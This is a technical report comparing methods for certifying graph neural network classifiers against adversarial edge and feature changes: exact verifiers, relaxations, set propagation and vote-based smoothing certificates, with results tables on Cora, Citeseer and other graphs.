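|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undecided | undecided | 1 | 11 | 12 | unknown |
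| 2 | deleted | kept | 0 | 14 | 12 | no attack |
| 3 | kept | undecided | 1 | 11 | 10 | no attack |

Each call is fast, and for sum and max aggregation its running time grows at most with the number of layers times the square of the number of nodes. RobLight also stores all values from the previous call and recomputes only those that the latest decision can affect. When choosing an edge, it gives priority to those close to the target, since these tend to influence more of the final result.

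RobLight also tightens its bounds by multiplying by the weight matrix before aggregating. Suppose a neighbour has the values (1, 1), its edge is undecided, and the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. If RobLight aggregated first, it would bound the two values separately and get a difference between −1 and 1, because separate bounds allow one value to be counted without the other. When it multiplies first, the neighbour contributes $1 - 1 = 0$ whether or not the edge is there. This reordering works for sum and mean but not for max, which is why Lu and colleagues find max the hardest of the three for RobLight.

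### Results for four layers

Lu and colleagues compared the tools on networks with four layers and 32 hidden units per node. They used Cora, Citeseer and three smaller graphs, treated edges as directed and allowed only deletions. They tested every node with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, which gives 10,832 instances for the 2,708 nodes of Cora. Each instance ran on a single processor thread for at most 300 seconds.

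| Graph and aggregation | Instances | Solved by RobLight | Solved by GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 10,832 | 10,826 | 8,122 |
| Cora, max | 10,832 | 10,813 | 7,092 |
| Cora, mean | 10,832 | 10,832 | 7,473 |
| Citeseer, sum | 13,248 | 13,228 | 12,367 |
| Wisconsin, sum | 1,004 | 1,001 | 853 |

The six instances on Cora that RobLight failed to solve with sum aggregation all had a budget of 10.

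On Cora with sum aggregation, RobLight averages 0.22 seconds and GNNev 23.27, but these averages cover only the instances that each tool solved. GNNev's average leaves out 2,710 instances, so it understates GNNev's running time. Counting every unsolved instance as 300 seconds raises the averages to about 0.4 and 93 seconds, and the true gap could be larger.

When the tools had to consider only one rival class, SCIP-MPNN could also be included. On Cora, RobLight solved 10,812 instances, SCIP-MPNN 8,912 and GNNev 7,509. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order for the last two with three layers, although SCIP-MPNN ran on the slower open-source solver this time. RobLight's first place is less in doubt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms their tool, and the two papers share an author.

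Part of the gap has little to do with the hardness of the problem. With a budget of one, GNNev failed on 419 nodes of Cora, a graph with only 5,429 edges. A program could delete each edge in turn and run the network each time. At the smallest budgets, much of the solver's time presumably goes into handling a large encoding, so simple enumeration would have been a useful baseline.

GNNev tends to be faster on robust nodes, where it can often stop before encoding every layer, while RobLight is faster on nodes that are not robust, because its first step often finds an attack early in the search.

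In the run that measured how many edge deletions each label on Cora withstands, 1,447 of the 2,708 nodes kept their label whatever the attacker deleted. Another 580 could lose it after a single deletion, and 349 withstood one deletion but not two. Robustness to deletions alone may be easy to achieve on Cora because its nodes have only two incoming edges on average.

### Classifying whole graphs

For graph classification, Lu and colleagues used four layers with 16 hidden units and a time limit of 600 seconds. The attacker could add or delete an edge between any two nodes, with at most five changes in total. An average Enzymes graph has about 33 nodes, or 528 pairs of nodes, so there are about 340 billion ways to make exactly five changes. They tested each graph with six combinations of global and local budgets.

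With sum aggregation and one rival class, RobLight solved all 1,128 MUTAG instances and SCIP-MPNN solved 478. On Enzymes, RobLight solved 3,385 of 3,600 instances and SCIP-MPNN solved 672. RobLight averaged 15.9 seconds on Enzymes and SCIP-MPNN averaged 114.0, but each average again covers only the instances that solver solved. The next table gives RobLight's results against all rival classes.

| Graphs and aggregation | Instances | Solved | Of these, robust |
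|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, sum | 1,128 | 1,128 | 58 |
| MUTAG, max | 1,128 | 1,128 | 3 |
| MUTAG, mean | 1,128 | 1,094 | 224 |
| Enzymes, sum | 3,600 | 3,556 | 160 |
| Enzymes, max | 3,600 | 3,586 | 115 |
| Enzymes, mean | 3,600 | 3,487 | 280 |

Most of these successes are attacks rather than certificates, which explains why RobLight solved more Enzymes instances against all rivals (3,556) than against one (3,385). With more rivals, an attack has more ways to succeed, so the search can stop sooner. On Enzymes with sum aggregation, robust instances took 17 seconds on average, compared with under four seconds for all solved instances. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly RobLight finds attacks on small graphs than of how well it certifies them.

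### How the search grows

To measure how much of the search RobLight avoids, Lu and colleagues define an exploration ratio $\alpha$. If there are $m$ fragile edges, it is the number for which

$$\text{number of calls} = 2^{\alpha(m+1)}.$$

A search that splits on every edge makes $2^{m+1} - 1$ calls, so its ratio is almost 1. On Cora with sum aggregation and a budget of 10, the average ratio was 0.29. At that ratio, a search over 40 fragile edges would make about 3,800 calls instead of about 2 trillion.

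The second number exaggerates the saving, because it ignores the budget. There are only about 1.2 billion ways to delete at most ten of 40 edges. RobLight still does far better than checking them all, but the number of calls keeps growing exponentially as long as the ratio stays the same. At the measured average of 0.005 milliseconds per call, the growth would look like this:

| Fragile edges | Calls at a ratio of 0.29 | Time |
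|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,800 | 0.02 seconds |
| 80 | 12 million | 1 minute |
| 120 | 37 billion | 2 days |

This is a rough extrapolation. Lu and colleagues report that the ratio is quite stable across robust instances with different numbers of edges, but with a fixed budget it must eventually fall, since the number of allowed graphs grows only like $m^{10}$. On the other hand, they averaged the ratio only over instances that every version of RobLight could solve, including one without any of the speed-ups, so the hardest cases are missing. The ratio was also higher with max aggregation on the Texas graph, at 0.49, which would mean more than a million calls for 40 edges.

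In the same experiment, the average time on the Cora instances was 0.002 seconds with all the speed-ups and 5.1 seconds with none. Dividing these times by the average time per call suggests roughly 400 calls with the speed-ups and 25,000 without. Almost all of the reduction in calls comes from choosing edges near the target, and the rest of the gain in speed comes from making each call about 40 times faster.

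Bounds that use the budget made practically no difference to RobLight, although they had helped SCIP-MPNN a great deal. A likely reason is that the budget in this experiment was 10, and most nodes have far fewer than 10 edges. If the budget lets the attacker delete every edge at a node, it doesn't tighten the bounds on the sum at that node.

### Where the published results stop

On a large graph, an attacker who can add edges has far more options than one who can only delete them. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so there are about 7.3 million possible directed edges. Hojny and colleagues restrict their node-classification tests to deletions because the set of graphs would otherwise be too large, and RobLight's node-classification tests are also limited to deletions. Liu and colleagues test additions, but only from a list with one randomly chosen new edge per node, and their answer is exact only for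 that list. The owner of a fake account would not be limited to one random candidate, so these tests are weak evidence about the threat that a social platform faces.

The tools also differ in whether others can check a "robust" verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that methods based on mixed-integer programming permit checkable certificates, whereas RobLight cannot generate them. In principle, RobLight could save its search tree so that another program could recompute the bounds at the end of each branch, but the record would be as long as the search itself.

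RobLight handles only edge changes. Lu and colleagues recommend existing verifiers such as Marabou for changes to features alone, which reduce to the feedforward case.

In their 2025 paper, Lu and colleagues call the scalability of exact methods "extremely limited" and say they know of no tool with reported exact results beyond four layers and 32 hidden units per layer. They say RobLight itself can handle more than four layers, but they did not include a comparison because the other solvers timed out on every example.

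## Certificates that may fail to decide

Many published certificates run in polynomial time, even though certification is coNP-hard, because they solve an easier problem. Some are incomplete methods, which compute outer bounds on the network's output and may fail to reach a decision. Others replace the network with a vote among many of its predictions and certify the outcome of the vote.

A fast method that gives only valid proofs for the original network must miss some robust labels unless P = NP. If it certified every robust label, a failure to certify would show that an attack exists, so the method would decide a coNP-complete problem. This argument does not show how many robust labels a method misses on real graphs.

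### Straight lines around a ReLU

Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 certificate for feature changes is a convex relaxation. It lets binary features take any value between 0 and 1, and treats each undecided ReLU as if its on/off variable could be fractional. For an input $y$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the largest output this allows is

$$\frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}.$$

The allowed points form a triangle between this line and the true ReLU. If $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $y = 0$, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to ½.

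The result is a linear program. Zügner and Günnemann work with its dual, a second linear program in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. A verifier can therefore stop before reaching the optimum and still have a proven bound.

A simple example shows how the error grows with depth. Suppose every node in a network has four neighbours and starts with a value between −1 and 1. In each layer, a node with value $y$ sends its neighbours the message $y - \mathrm{ReLU}(y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$, and its next value is the sum of the messages it receives. The message is 0 for every $y$, so all later values are 0 too. When $y = 0$, however, the relaxation allows one ReLU to be 0 and the other ½, so the message can be anything from −½ to ½. The sum of four such messages can be anything from −2 to 2, so the next layer's input bounds are twice as wide and its triangles twice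 as large.

| After layer | True value | Bounds, 4 neighbours | Bounds, 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 to 2 | −10 to 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 to 4 | −100 to 100 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 to 8 | −1,000 to 1,000 |

If a label flips only when the final value exceeds 5, the relaxation can certify the label with two layers and four neighbours but not with three layers. Trained networks behave similarly, as the widening bounds in the GNNev tests showed.

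Edge changes add another source of error, since the products of edges and neighbours' values also need bounds. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), Zügner and Günnemann handled edge changes in a later paper with a jointly constrained bilinear program, an optimisation problem containing such products.

Chen and colleagues measure how many nodes a method leaves undecided by running two certifiers for feature changes. One approves only robust nodes, while the other approves every robust node and possibly some that are not. The nodes on which they disagree are undecided, and having fewer of them over a range of budgets indicates a tighter pair.

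### Propagating sets through the network

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) computes a set that contains every possible output. If no output in the set has a wrong label, the network is robust. The paper represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which describe each value as a polynomial in factors that range from −1 to 1. Values that depend on each other share factors.

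The message $y - \mathrm{ReLU}(y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ shows why this matters. Interval arithmetic keeps only a range for each term, −1 to 1 for $y$ and 0 to 1 for each ReLU, so it bounds the message between −2 and 2. A polynomial zonotope writes $y$ as a factor $\alpha$ and replaces each ReLU with a polynomial plus an error term. With straight lines, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ becomes $\tfrac12\alpha + \tfrac14$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ becomes $-\tfrac12\alpha + \tfrac14$, each with an error of at most ¼. The terms with $\alpha$ cancel, so the message lies between −½ and ½, as in the triangle relaxation. With the quadratic $\tfrac12\alpha^2 + \tfrac12\alpha + \tfrac1{16}$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and its mirror image for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$, each error is at most 1/16 and the message lies between −⅛ and ⅛.

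For uncertain edges, Ladner and colleagues let the edge weight be anything from 0 to 1, so the set also includes graphs with fractional edges. A graph convolution divides messages by square roots of the nodes' degrees, so the method must also enclose the possible values of these square roots. Multiplying the sets is exact but increases the number of terms. With $h$ uncertain edges, each message-passing step multiplies the number of terms by a factor of order $h^3$, so $k$ steps multiply it by order $h^{3k}$. The amount of computation is therefore polynomial in the number of uncertain edges if the depth is fixed, but exponential in the depth.

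For three steps, the bound is of order $h^9$. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than the number of graphs, $2^h$, only when there are at least 52 uncertain edges. The bound seems pessimistic, since in the experiments the time for enumeration grew very quickly while the time for the zonotopes stayed low. The method can also merge terms to save time, but this makes the sets larger.

The attacker may change any combination of the uncertain edges, however many, so a label that survives three changes but not thirty gets no certificate if thirty edges are uncertain.

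Ladner and colleagues tested networks with 64 hidden units per node and the smooth activation tanh, which the on/off encoding of exact solvers cannot represent. With three message-passing steps, they verified almost all sampled graphs from Proteins, a set of protein structures, and a smaller share of those from Enzymes. They also report high verification rates on Cora with two and three steps. In every test, the attacker could not alter a spanning tree of the graph. On the protein datasets, normalised features could change by at most 0.001, because the networks were not robust to larger changes.

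*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding et al., 2026) applies set propagation to models of power grids. The graph is fixed, but the measurements at its nodes and the electrical properties of its lines are uncertain. The method computes all linear steps exactly, so only the ReLUs add values that the network cannot produce.

Tumlin and colleagues report tighter guarantees than CORA, the software of Ladner and colleagues, gives on graph classifiers with ReLU. The comparison may be unfair because the two groups define the input set differently. Tumlin and colleagues give each feature a single factor that all nodes share, so the feature rises or falls at every node together. Ladner and colleagues give every feature of every node its own factor, which also covers an attacker who raises a value at one node and lowers it at another.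 Unless both tools received the same set, part of the difference in tightness could come from the weaker attacker that Tumlin and colleagues assume.

### A vote over random graphs

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which works with any GNN. To label a node, the method generates many random versions of the graph, in which each possible link between that node and another keeps its original state with probability $\beta$ and flips otherwise. The GNN labels the node in each version, and the method outputs the most frequent label. The certificate applies to that output, and the GNN's own prediction on the unmodified graph may still be easy to change.

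An attack has a limited effect because the noise might have made or undone the same change anyway. Suppose $\beta = 0.7$, there are two labels, and 90% of the random versions give "fake". The attacker changes one link. Before the attack, 70% of the random versions contain the link's original state, and afterwards only 30% do. In the worst case, the GNN gives "fake" in all versions with the original state and in two thirds of the others, which makes up the 90% as $70 + 20$. After the attack, "fake" still gets $30 + \tfrac23 \cdot 70 \approx 77\%$ of the votes, which is more than half, so the label is safe against one change.

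For more changes, Wang and colleagues sort the possible random graphs by how much less likely the attack makes them, and assign the winner's votes in that order. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that this is the worst case. Applying their theorem to two labels and $\beta = 0.7$ gives these requirements:

| Changes to certify | Required share of votes (more than) |
|---|---|
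| 1 | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 90.6% |
| 4 | 94.4% |
| 5 | 97.1% |

Computing the true shares would mean running the GNN on every possible random graph. Wang and colleagues instead sample graphs, usually 10,000, and compute bounds on the shares that hold with 99.9% confidence. There is a 0.1% chance that the sample gives wrong bounds, whatever the attacker does.

The number of samples also limits how many changes can be certified. By this report's own calculation, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 samples certifies at most 14 changes at $\beta = 0.7$. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 samples for their main result on Cora. Their smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy (the share of test nodes whose label is both correct and provably safe) of 0.55 for five changes, 0.50 for ten and 0.49 for fifteen. They tested 100 nodes and let the attacker change only links at the target node.

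### What "tight" means for smoothing

Wang and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight, meaning that if it covers $K$ changes, no method that knows only the noise and the bounds on the classifier's vote shares can certify more. This is because for every larger attack, there is some classifier with the same bounds whose smoothed version loses its label or ends in a tie. The label of a particular smoothed classifier may still withstand more than $K$ changes.

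The proof uses an artificial classifier built to be as fragile as possible. A trained GNN with the same vote shares may withstand many more changes. Wang and colleagues suggest using information about the particular GNN to improve the guarantee, but that would bring back the difficulty of analysing the network.

### The cost of noise

At $\beta = 0.7$, a paper in Cora, which has four real neighbours on average, gains about 800 random ones in every sample. At $\beta = 0.5$, the random links contain no information about the original graph, so the classifier effectively uses only the node features and the certified accuracy is the same for every budget.

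*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) adapts smoothing to sparse graphs, with separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. Protection against added edges still conflicts with accuracy. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *AuditVotes* that accuracy on unattacked graphs falls below 0.5 with an addition probability of only 0.1. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) avoids most spurious edges by using noise that drops edges.

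Lai and colleagues keep the noise but clean up each random graph before passing it to the GNN, adding and removing edges according to how well two nodes' features match. They also discard votes in which the GNN has low confidence. The certificate remains valid with the clean-up because smoothing works with any classifier, and the clean-up can count as part of the classifier. They prove a new theorem to cover the discarded votes.

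On Citeseer, with up to 20 added edges, the clean-up raised clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) from 14.7% to 70.9%. With both steps, certified accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.6%. A single classifier's certified accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, so the 70.9% and 72.6% must come from different versions of the classifier.

The poor baseline makes the improvement look more impressive than it is. Citeseer has six classes, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Since the clean-up uses features to identify reliable edges, some of the robustness may come from using the graph less.

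### A vote over parts of the graph

GNNCert, a 2024 certificate for graph classifiers, needs no random noise. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends it to node classification. It assigns each edge to one of $T$ parts using a hash function, which turns the names of the edge's two end nodes into a fixed but arbitrary number. Every part contains all the nodes and their features but only its own share of the edges. The GNN labels the target node in each part, and a majority vote decides the final label.

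Adding or deleting an edge affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If the winner has $c_A$ votes and the runner-up has $c_B$, the label is safe against

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_A - c_B - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\tau$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 30 parts vote 21 to 9 for "fake". In the worst case, each change moves one vote from "fake" to "real". After five changes the vote is 16 to 14, so five changes are certified. A sixth makes it 15 to 15, which is safe only if ties go to "fake". This certificate holds with certainty because it doesn't rely on sampling.

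The count is still conservative because it assumes that every affected part switches to the runner-up. It can't determine whether seven changes would flip the label. With a single part, the vote is just the original network's prediction, and the method certifies nothing.

An injected account with many links could change many votes. Li and Wang therefore offer a second way to divide the graph. They treat each link as two directed edges and put all edges leaving the same node into the same part. A new account then influences the target in only one part, however many links it has.

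The proof covers a changed node's effect on other nodes, but not changes to the target node's own features, which appear in every part and could flip all the votes at once. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a fake account that edits its own profile, although Li and Wang mention such edits in their motivating example.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a divide-and-vote method to defend against changes to the training data. It reports certificates for up to 25 changes on node-classification datasets and 30 on graph-classification datasets. On Cora-ML, clean accuracy is 0.68, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary GCN.

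### How much of the graph the parts still use

Li and Wang report a certified node accuracy of about 70% for 200 arbitrary changes. The winner's lead can't exceed the number of parts, so 200 changes require at least 400 parts. Their stated defaults are 30 parts for node classification and 300 for graph classification, which allow at most 15 and 150 changes. The running times suggest that they swapped these two numbers, but even 300 parts would not be enough. They also tested other numbers of parts, so the result for 200 changes presumably comes from a test with more parts.

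With so many parts, the certificate gives little information about the graph. A node in Cora-ML has fewer than six links on average. If there are 300 parts, a node with six links has a link in at most six of them. In the other 294 or more, the node is isolated, and the GNN always gives it the same label because its features are the same. That label is then safe against at least 143 changes, even if the other six parts all vote for a single rival. For most nodes, the vote returns the label that the GNN would give without any links.

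This may also explain why the method reduces accuracy so little. The table lists clean accuracies for a GCN and for the two ways of dividing the graph.

| Graph | Ordinary GCN | Vote, divided by edge | Vote, divided by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Citeseer | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Pubmed | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Amazon-C | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

### Which comparisons are fair

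A classifier that uses only a node's own features is a baseline for all these results. Edge changes cannot affect it, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget. A certificate for a GNN is useful against edge attacks only if the GNN's certified accuracy is higher than this baseline's.

Exact tools report the share of labels that are robust, which differs from certified accuracy because it also counts labels that are robust but wrong. The results also depend on which nodes are tested. Lai and colleagues point out that if the test nodes were already in the training graph, a model can remember the clean graph and appear perfectly robust. They therefore test on nodes the model has never seen, and a fair comparison would use the same setting for every method.

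Li and Wang's comparison with Bi-RS, a smoothing method for injected nodes, is more convincing. Bi-RS assumes that each new node has at most five links, while the vote divided by node allows any number. The vote still had higher certified accuracy for the same number of injected nodes. Certification on Pubmed took 43 seconds with the vote and almost 17 hours with Bi-RS, which ran the GNN on 50,000 random graphs.

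The main argument for voting certificates is that they are fast and work on large graphs. They need only the GNN's predictions, so a deeper or wider network takes longer to run but doesn't make the proof harder. Li and Wang tested a six-layer network on Pubmed, whereas published results for exact tools cover at most four layers. They also applied their method to a graph of Amazon products with 2.4 million nodes and 62 million edges. With 80 parts, the vote took 107 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a single run of the network, and accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.68.
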